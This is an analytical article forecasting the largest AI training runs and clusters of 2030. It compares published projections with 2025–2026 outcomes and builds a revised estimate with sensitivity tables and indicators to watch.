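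| Forecast | Quantity forecast | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | Hardware cost | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Largest cluster | 100 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 6e29* |
| Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 | Largest supercomputer | 9 | 20 million | $200 billion | 1.3e29* |
| Epoch AI, May 2025, low | Investment in largest cluster | 1.4* | 3 million* | $30 billion | 4e28* |
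| Epoch AI, May 2025, median | Investment in largest cluster | 9* | 20 million* | $200 billion | 2.5e29* |
| Epoch AI, May 2025, high | Investment in largest cluster | 45* | 100 million* | $1 trillion | 1.3e30* |
| EPRI, August 2025 | Power of largest run | 4–16 | 9–36 million* | $90–360 billion* | 1e29 to 5e29* |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Largest run and its inputs | About 10 | 22 million* | $200 billion | 1e29 |
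| Nesov, 2026, for 2030 | Largest pretraining run | 7 (IT power) | 18 million* | $180 billion* | 1e29 |
| Nesov, 2026, for 2031 | Largest pretraining run | 11 (IT power) | 35 million* | $350 billion* | 2.2e29 |
| Dean, April 2025, for 2027 only | Leading company's fleet, and its largest run | 10 | 15–20 million | Not given | 2e28 |

Four of the central estimates for 2030 are around 20 million H100-equivalents, but they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Epoch AI staff worked on every 2025 forecast in the table except Dean's, using much of the same data. Nesov's 2026 series relies more on analysts' estimates of future AI capacity, so its agreement with the others is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other.

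Aschenbrenner's power figure is high partly because he leaves out efficiency improvements. He allows 1 kW for each H100-equivalent, roughly what an H100 server needed in 2024. At the efficiency Pilz and colleagues expect for 2030, the same 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 45 GW.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the disagreement about FLOP comes from run length. In one case that Epoch AI considered in 2024, a 5 GW campus running for a little over 300 days reaches 2e29 FLOP. Nesov's 2030 run has 7 GW and reaches only half as much. But Epoch AI's 5 GW includes cooling and other overhead, which leaves about 4.2 GW for the computing equipment. Dividing by power and time gives:

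Epoch AI: 2e29 FLOP ÷ (4.2 GW × 10 months) ≈ 4.8e27 FLOP per gigawatt-month

Nesov: 1e29 FLOP ÷ (7 GW × 3 months) ≈ 4.8e27 FLOP per gigawatt-month

The two forecasts therefore agree about the hardware. If Nesov's run lasted seven months, as in the main 2024 projection, it would reach about 2.3e29 FLOP.

Run length affects the power forecasts in the opposite direction. EPRI took the growth in compute as given, so if run length increases more slowly, developers need bigger clusters. If runs had kept lengthening at their long-term rate of 26% a year, the same method would have given about 40% less power in 2030. Epoch AI acknowledged that if run length is limited, developers might accept slower growth in compute. In that case, the upper part of the 4–16 GW range would be too high.

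The forecasts are also for different dates. Nesov's "2030 model" trains on hardware installed by the end of 2029, while a developer could start the "2031 model" in late 2030. The 2024 projection was for what would be feasible by the end of the decade, so Nesov's figure of 2.2e29 is arguably the closer match. Pilz and colleagues' forecast is for June 2030. If the largest run grows 3x a year, moving the date by six months changes the forecast by a factor of 1.7.

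The forecasts of single runs also depend on the share of the fleet used for the run. Nesov's 28 GW fleet would support a run of about 4e28 FLOP at a 10% share, but more than 3e29 at 80%. The forecasts of clusters don't need this assumption because they don't cover how the owner will use the machine. Reading them as forecasts of training runs means assuming that one run will fill the whole cluster.

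The figures in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* are also inconsistent with each other. The report describes the largest models of 2030 as using 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, that would be 5e29 FLOP, five times the report's figure of 1e29. The power figure also suggests a larger run, since 10 GW at the efficiency calculated above would complete 1e29 FLOP in about two and a half months. Epoch AI extrapolated each quantity separately from historical data, so the results don't have to match exactly. The 1e29 figure is best read as the nearest power of ten.

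### Extending trends and adding up plans

Most of the 2025 forecasts extend a trend, a method that can cover years beyond companies' plans. In early 2025, Pilz and colleagues knew of no existing campus above 1 GW, so a forecaster who counted only existing sites would have had little basis for a 9 GW estimate.

The measured growth rate depends on which machines the forecaster includes. Pilz and colleagues included government supercomputers, which had led the field in 2019 but had grown more slowly. The leading company-owned machines had grown 2.7x a year, compared with 2.5x when government machines were included. Pilz and colleagues noted that using only company-owned machines would give higher projections.

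Trend forecasts can also exceed physical limits. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips while it was under way, and that the installed stock was growing 2.3x a year. Over five years the stock would grow 64-fold. If the largest run grew 1,000-fold over that time without getting longer, it would need about 39% of all AI chips. That is possible in principle, but it would require one company to acquire a share that none has come close to using for a single run. EPRI did not model supply limits either, and said it was unclear whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030.

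The alternative is to add up operating sites, construction and announcements. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) does this for all American data centres, state by state. It projects that they will use 9% to 17% of the country's electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. That range is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios. Such large revisions are typical of the method, because the total rises whenever companies announce more projects. The method tends to miss unannounced sites in distant years, and it can overestimate capacity in nearer years if projects are late or the forecaster counts some of them twice. It also doesn't show how much of the capacity will go to training.

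Dean and Nesov combined the two approaches. Both used suppliers' or analysts' expectations for the next few years of hardware, then assumed how much of it one company would have and how much of that would go to one run. Nesov's two forecasts show how much the assumption about a single run's share matters. The 2025 forecast treated the 2028 training system as a single $140 billion purchase, and the 2026 forecast treated it as 3 GW of a 10 GW fleet. At 16-bit precision, the system in the 2026 forecast has a fifth of the computing power of the one in the 2025 forecast. The forecast itself fell less, from 5e28 to 2e28 FLOP, because Nesov now expects developers to train in 8-bit.

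### Predictions that have fallen due

The table compares predictions for 2025 and 2026 with the best estimates of what happened. The compute figures for 2026 models are inferred from hardware.

| Prediction | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: largest cluster, around 2026 | 1 million H100-equivalents, 1 GW | Colossus 2 in November 2026: 1.48 million, 1.25 GW of IT power |
| Pilz and colleagues: largest supercomputer, June 2026 | 500,000 H100-equivalents, 600 MW | Colossus 2: 1.11 million, 946 MW of IT power |
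| Dean: world stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
| Dean: leading company's average fleet, 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | OpenAI: about 900,000 |
| Dean: largest run finished by May 2025 | 1e27 FLOP | Grok 3: 4.6e26 |
| Dean: largest run finished by February 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | Mythos, released in April: about 1.3e27 |
| *Slowdown After 2028*: possible run at Abilene, 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | GPT-6 Astra: about 1.6e27 |

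Aschenbrenner forecast the size of the largest cluster most accurately. He projected a tenfold increase every two years, or 3.2x a year, almost the same as the 3.3x that Epoch AI has measured for the record site since August 2024. Pilz and colleagues were too low by more than half. Colossus 2 reached their June 2027 projections for computing capacity and power a year early. Using the growth rate for company-owned machines would have made their forecast only a little more accurate, since it gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026.

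Dean was nearest on total hardware. The table's figure for OpenAI's average fleet assumes steady growth during 2025 between two year-end estimates from Epoch AI. Dean's prediction of a world stock of 40 million in 2026 now looks too low, since the stock is on course for about 53 million. The financial predictions were also slightly low. Dean expected the leading company to have revenue of $45 billion in 2026, and Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months.

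Dean also expected a few companies to use a much larger share of the world's compute, with two or three holding 15–20% each by the end of 2027. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together still had less than a fifth of the world total, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

Dean's predictions of training runs were two to three times too high even though the hardware predictions were good. The calculation for the run due by February 2026 shows why. Dean gave the leading company 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents and assumed that 40% of its compute would go to one run:

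18 million × 9% × 40% ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

Eight months on that many chips, at 16-bit precision and 30% utilisation, gives 4e27 FLOP. In Nesov's reconstruction, Mythos used the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s for three months, about a ninth of the chip time. The difference in FLOP was much smaller because Nesov assumed 8-bit arithmetic and higher utilisation. OpenAI had a fleet of about the size Dean expected, but leading companies spread their chips over more jobs.

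Nesov's 2025 figure was too high for a similar reason. It was an estimate of the compute that the whole Abilene campus could provide in three and a half months at 16-bit precision. The campus was built roughly as planned, but Astra needed only about a quarter of its GPUs. Astra's size does not refute the figure as an estimate of Abilene's capacity, but the figure would have been a poor forecast of the actual run unless Astra trained for about seven months instead of three.

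EPRI did not publish a figure for 2026, but its growth rates imply that the largest run would draw 330 to 490 MW by the middle of that year. Astra's cluster probably drew 240 to 300 MW including cooling, if OpenAI used little more than 100,000 GPUs. Mythos would be within EPRI's range under Nesov's assumptions. EPRI's forecast may therefore be a little high so far, but two uncertain estimates are not enough to reject it.

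Epoch AI's prediction that ten notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2026 is harder to judge. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, listed only three in mid-2026: Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The count may be low mostly because compute estimates are missing for other models. Epoch AI did better in predicting that models above 1e27 FLOP would appear about a year after the first ones above 1e26. Mythos and Astra fit that timing if their inferred compute figures are right.

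None of these forecasts has been clearly more accurate about the size of the largest run than the 2024 projection, whose path was within about a factor of two of Astra. The projection's growth rate came from past training runs, which already reflected how developers divided their chips. That advantage may not last until 2030, because the projection's argument for feasibility depends on developers devoting a much larger share of their chips to one run.

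### The next tests

Dean's next prediction is a run of 2e28 FLOP finished by March 2027. All of Colossus 2, at its November 2026 size, would take about six and a half months to do that much computation in 8-bit arithmetic. The prediction will almost certainly fail unless a developer is already well into such a run across several sites. Nesov's figure for 2027, 6e27 FLOP, is much easier to reach and matches what Nvidia's planned 400,000 GPUs could do in three months.

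The size of the largest site in 2028 will help show which cluster forecasts are more accurate. Aschenbrenner expected about 10 million H100-equivalents around that year, and Pilz and colleagues expected 3 million in June 2028. Based on its tracking of construction, Epoch AI projects 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion campus in January 2028 and 5.1 million at OpenAI's New Mexico campus at the end of that year. If those projections hold, Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 will be about twice the actual figure, whereas his forecast for 2026 was slightly too low.

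The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from a crowd of forecasters, asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Mythos and Astra have probably both passed that level. But the organisers will decide the answer from Epoch AI's database or other researchers' estimates, so the outcome depends on whether someone publishes a credible estimate for a model whose developer has not disclosed its training compute.

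## Producing a revised estimate for 2030, step by step

A forecaster can estimate the largest training run of 2030 by starting from the chips one company will have, or by extending growth from the largest run of 2026. The first method gives about 9e28 FLOP, a little under half the 2024 projection. The second gives 6e28 to 1e30 FLOP, depending on the growth rate. Both calculations are illustrations with stated inputs, which readers can replace with their own.

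### Building up from a company's fleet

The example uses OpenAI because it has disclosed more about its computing capacity than its competitors have. The low and high values are judgements, each meant to leave about a 10% chance of a more extreme outcome.

1. Estimate the company's fleet in mid-2030, in gigawatts of IT power. The low value is 12 GW, which assumes that OpenAI reaches its forecast for 2027 and then stops growing. The central value is 20 GW, which assumes growth of 23% a year after 2027, the rate at which the cloud companies' cash flow has grown. The high value is 30 GW, the capacity that OpenAI told investors it would have by 2030, according to Quartz (2026).
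2. Choose the share of the fleet that one run will use. The low value of 10% is close to GPT-6 Astra's share and the high value of 30% is close to GPT-4.5's. The central value of 20% is halfway between them.
3. Convert power into computing speed. Rubin chips provide about 5e21 FLOP/s per gigawatt in 8-bit arithmetic, which is the central value. The low value is 3.5e21, for a run that draws half its power for older Blackwell chips. The high value is 6.4e21, which adds one more year of the usual 1.28x gain in efficiency.
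4. Adjust for numerical precision. The central case uses 8-bit arithmetic throughout, so the multiplier is 1. It falls to 0.6 if a fifth of the operations stay in 16-bit, which is 4.4 times slower on Rubin. It rises to 1.33 if half of the operations move to 4-bit, which is twice as fast.
5. Choose the average utilisation. The low value is 25%, which assumes that reinforcement learning takes half of the chip time and runs at 10%, while pretraining runs at 40%. The central value is 35%, with reinforcement learning taking a sixth of the time. The high value is 45%, for a well-tuned run that is nearly all pretraining.
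6. Choose the length of the run. Three months is about how long GPT-4 took. Five months is near the longest worthwhile run for a developer whose budget is growing, and eight months is near the limit for one whose budget is fixed.
7. Multiply the inputs. In the central case:

20 GW × 20% × 5e21 FLOP/s per GW × 1 × 0.35 × 1.3e7 s ≈ 9e28 FLOP

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 12 GW | 20 GW | 30 GW |
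| Fleet share | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Power for the run | 1.2 GW | 4 GW | 9 GW |
| 8-bit speed per GW | 3.5e21 FLOP/s | 5e21 FLOP/s | 6.4e21 FLOP/s |
| Precision multiplier | 0.6 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Length | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Training compute | 5e27 FLOP | 9e28 FLOP | 7e29 FLOP |
| Compared with 2e29 | One-fortieth | A little under half | 3.6 times |

The central case is a likely run, and it is smaller than the 2024 projection. The largest feasible run is now larger than that projection, because OpenAI could train a model with about 5e29 FLOP if it used 80% of the same 20 GW fleet for seven months.

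OpenAI's budget provides a check on the projected fleet. The company spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, when its average capacity was about 1.25 GW, or $13 billion per gigawatt. Its planned spending for 2026 implies about the same price. At that price, the central path would cost about $820 billion from 2026 to 2030. Bao and Zhang, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, report that OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion by 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, gives a higher figure of $856 billion from an investor presentation. The cost of the central path is roughly in line with OpenAI's budget, but reaching 30 GW at the end of 2030 would cost about $940 billion unless computing became cheaper.

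Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 GW of Blackwell chips could complete a run of 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilisation. The steps above give the same answer for those inputs, which is a check on the conversion from power to compute. The central case gets more compute from 4 GW because it uses newer chips and runs them for longer.

A 4 GW run would probably need more than one campus. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that data links between sites would support runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP if they kept improving at their usual rate. Power supply does not look limiting either, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects current efforts to expand it to be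 enough for runs of around 10 GW.

### Extending growth from the largest run of 2026

The second method needs only a starting run and a growth rate. The table gives the projected size of the largest run at the end of 2030, starting from Astra's estimated 1.6e27 FLOP or, for comparison, from Grok 4's 5e26.

| Growth per year | From Astra's release, September 2026 | Astra still the record in December 2026 | Grok 4 still the record in December 2026 |
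|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 8e28 | 6e28 | 2e28 |
| 3x | 1.8e29 | 1.3e29 | 4e28 |
| 4x | 6e29 | 4e29 | 1.3e29 |
| 5x | 1.6e30 | 1e30 | 3e29 |

The middle column is the best one to use because no larger run was known by early December 2026. The dates in the first column differ by only three months, but choosing one over another changes the result by 30% to 60%.

The first method's central result corresponds to growth of about 2.75x a year from December 2026, so the two methods agree if growth is between 2.5x and 3x. They disagree at 4x or 5x because extrapolating a growth rate doesn't factor in how many chips the company has. With all other inputs at their central values, a run of 4e29 FLOP would need about 18 GW, or nearly 90% of the fleet. A run of 1e30 FLOP would need about 43 GW, more than twice the fleet.

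Training compute could grow 4–5x a year in the past because OpenAI's fleet was growing 4x a year and runs were getting longer. In the central case, the fleet's computing power grows only about 2x a year from 2026 to 2030. The largest run grows faster than the fleet, partly because it lasts five months instead of three, but mainly because OpenAI gives it 20% of the fleet, up from perhaps 7% for Astra. If the share stayed at 7%, the largest run would be about 3e28 FLOP.

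The share may not rise that much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. If AI agents take over more of the research, they will use chips that could otherwise go to the largest run. But OpenAI has plenty of room to raise the share.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

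| Rank | Input | Result with low value (FLOP) | Result with high value (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fleet share | 4.6e28 | 1.4e29 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Length of the run | 5.5e28 | 1.5e29 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Size of the fleet | 5.5e28 | 1.4e29 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Precision | 5.5e28 | 1.2e29 | 2.2 |
| 5 | Chip efficiency | 6.4e28 | 1.2e29 | 1.8 |
| 6 | Utilisation | 6.6e28 | 1.2e29 | 1.8 |

No single high value is enough to reach 2e29 FLOP, but some pairs are. For example, a run that used 30% of the fleet for eight months would reach 2.2e29. Fleet share could change the result by more than the table shows, because a company can choose a share far outside the range. A share of 80%, with nothing else changed, would raise the result to 3.7e29.

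The ranking depends on the width of each range. Someone with inside knowledge of OpenAI's next training run might know the share and length fairly well, and then the size of the fleet would be the largest uncertainty.

### Why the all-high case misleads

Each high value has about a 10% chance of being exceeded. If the inputs were independent, the chance of exceeding all six would be one in a million. The high case of 7e29 FLOP and the low case of 5e27 FLOP are therefore both far less likely than any of the individual values in them. OpenAI could pass the low case in 2027 by training for about three months on the 400,000 GPUs that Nvidia plans to bring online.

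The inputs are not fully independent, though. A larger fleet usually comes with a smaller fleet share, which makes it even less likely that every input will be high. An investment boom could make that outcome somewhat more likely by funding both a larger fleet and newer chips.

A better method is to draw a random value for each input, calculate the result, and repeat this many times to see the spread. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's IT power at the end of 2025, with ranges for rounding, for the accuracy of OpenAI's figure, and for whether that figure included cooling. The random draws gave a 90% interval of 1,440 to 2,290 MW, which is narrower than the 1,230 to 2,440 MW range from multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends.

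With six inputs, the difference is much larger. Treating them as independent gives an 80% interval of roughly 3e28 to 2e29 FLOP for OpenAI's largest run, instead of 5e27 to 7e29.

The largest run in the world could come from any of several companies, so its likely size is somewhat larger than the estimate for OpenAI alone. The errors in Astra's compute also widen the range from the second method. Taking both into account, a reasonable combined estimate is:

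| | Largest run by the end of 2030 (FLOP) | Growth per year from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3e28 | 2.1x |
| Central | 1e29 | 2.8x |
| High | 3e29 | 3.7x |

If the low and high values bound an 80% interval, the chance of a run of at least 2e29 FLOP is about one in five. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online discussion of AI scaling, puts the total increase in training compute from 2022 to 2030 at 2,000x to 10,000x. Starting from GPT-4, that gives 4e28 to 2e29 FLOP, within the same range. The lower figure assumes that developers still have no 5 GW training systems in 2030 and must use 16-bit arithmetic for their largest models.

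### How such an estimate goes wrong

**Treating announcements as capacity.** Adding all 10 GW of OpenAI's Ohio campus to the central fleet would raise the estimate by half, but Deutscher reports that construction will continue through 2032. The Information reports that executives boast about unbuilt sites so often that people in the industry joke about "bragawatts". An estimate may contain this error if it requires the fleet to grow faster than the threefold a year OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025.

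A forecaster can also discount announcements too heavily. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* cites reports that about half of the American data centres due to open are delayed or cancelled, but many of the delayed sites will still count towards the 2030 estimate.

Counting efficiency gains as extra FLOP makes the estimate far too high. Better algorithms might cut the compute needed for a given result by 3x a year, or 81x over four years, and multiplying the central estimate by 81 gives 7e30 FLOP. A forecaster can catch the error by dividing this figure by the most FLOP the chips could perform during the run, which gives a utilisation of about 2,800%.

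**Choosing a flattering start date.** *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve models released since 2012 and finds growth of 3.5x a year. It notes that excluding BERT-Large, an unusually small model, raises the rate towards an earlier published estimate of 4.2x. Over four years, the higher rate gives a result about twice as large. The paper also starts its projections from 3e26 FLOP in 2026, which is less than Grok 4 used in 2025. A forecaster can check for this error by removing the first, last and most extreme models one at a time. If the projection changes by more than about 2x, the fitted rate is too sensitive to individual models to use alone.

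The lack of a new record training run is weak evidence of a slowdown. In late 2025, after GPT-5, the publication Transformer asked where the really big models had gone. But companies were still building data centres, as Epoch AI observed at the time, and the much larger Astra followed in 2026. If no new record appears while companies keep buying chips, they have most likely chosen smaller runs or not disclosed a large one. A slowdown in what they can train would also show up in chip sales, construction and spending.

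### Observations that should change the estimate

The last column gives the change to the central estimate of 1e29 FLOP. The sizes of these changes are judgements based on how far each observation would move one of the inputs.

| Date | Observation | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Any time in 2027 | Credible evidence that Astra trained for about seven months | Raise by 40% |
| Summer 2027 | Lenders have paid out less than half of the $24 billion expected by then for Anthropic's TPUs | Cut by 10% |
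| August 2027 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue is above $300 billion | Raise by 25% |
| August 2027 | The same revenue is below $150 billion | Cut by 30% |
| Late 2027 | Broadcom has delivered little of the 1.3 GW of OpenAI-designed chips planned for its 2027 financial year | Cut by 5–10% |
| End of 2027 | OpenAI has at least 15 GW | Raise by 25% |
| End of 2027 | OpenAI has 8 GW or less | Cut by a third |
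| End of 2027 | The largest run is above 1e28 FLOP | Raise by 50–100% |
| End of 2027 | The largest run is below 2.5e27 FLOP | Cut by 40% |
| Early 2028 | Large technology companies' capital expenditure for 2027 was no higher than in 2026 | Cut by 30% |
| Mid-2028 | Neither Meta's Hyperion nor Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin is near its projected size | Cut by 20% |
| Any time in 2028 | A leading developer uses at least 30% of its fleet for one run | Raise by 50% |
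| Any time in 2028 | A leading developer trains its largest model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic | Raise by 30% |
| End of 2028 | The largest run is above 4e28 FLOP | Triple |
| End of 2028 | The largest run is below 5e27 FLOP | Cut by 60% |

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates combined revenue of $105 billion a year for August 2026, and the revenue thresholds start from that figure. Growth to $300 billion would be slower than in the first eight months of 2026 but would still nearly triple revenue. The companies could then pay for larger fleets, though serving more customers would use part of the added capacity.

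Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a forecast of over $1 trillion in capital expenditure for 2027. If spending matches that forecast, the central estimate needs no change. Lee expected in 2025 that the Fairwater campus would be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. Five months at that rate would be about 2.4e28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 15 times Astra's estimated compute. A delay of a few months would have little effect on the 2030 estimate, but a delay of a year at both campuses would suggest that the largest sites take longer to build than the central case allows.

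Observations about the largest run need the most caution, because a developer may already be training a larger model that it has not announced. At 2.8x a year, the largest run would reach about 4.5e27 FLOP at the end of 2027 and 1.3e28 a year later. The lack of a new record in 2027 would be weaker evidence of a slowdown than the lack of one in 2028.

The changes should not all be multiplied together. If OpenAI has only 8 GW at the end of 2027 and the largest run is still about 2e27 FLOP, the shortage of chips may explain the small run. Multiplying both cuts would then count the same shortage twice and reduce the estimate to 4e28. Re-entering 8 GW as the fleet at the end of 2027 and repeating the steps would reduce it to about 7e28. The small run would justify a further cut only if it had also used an unusually small share of the fleet.
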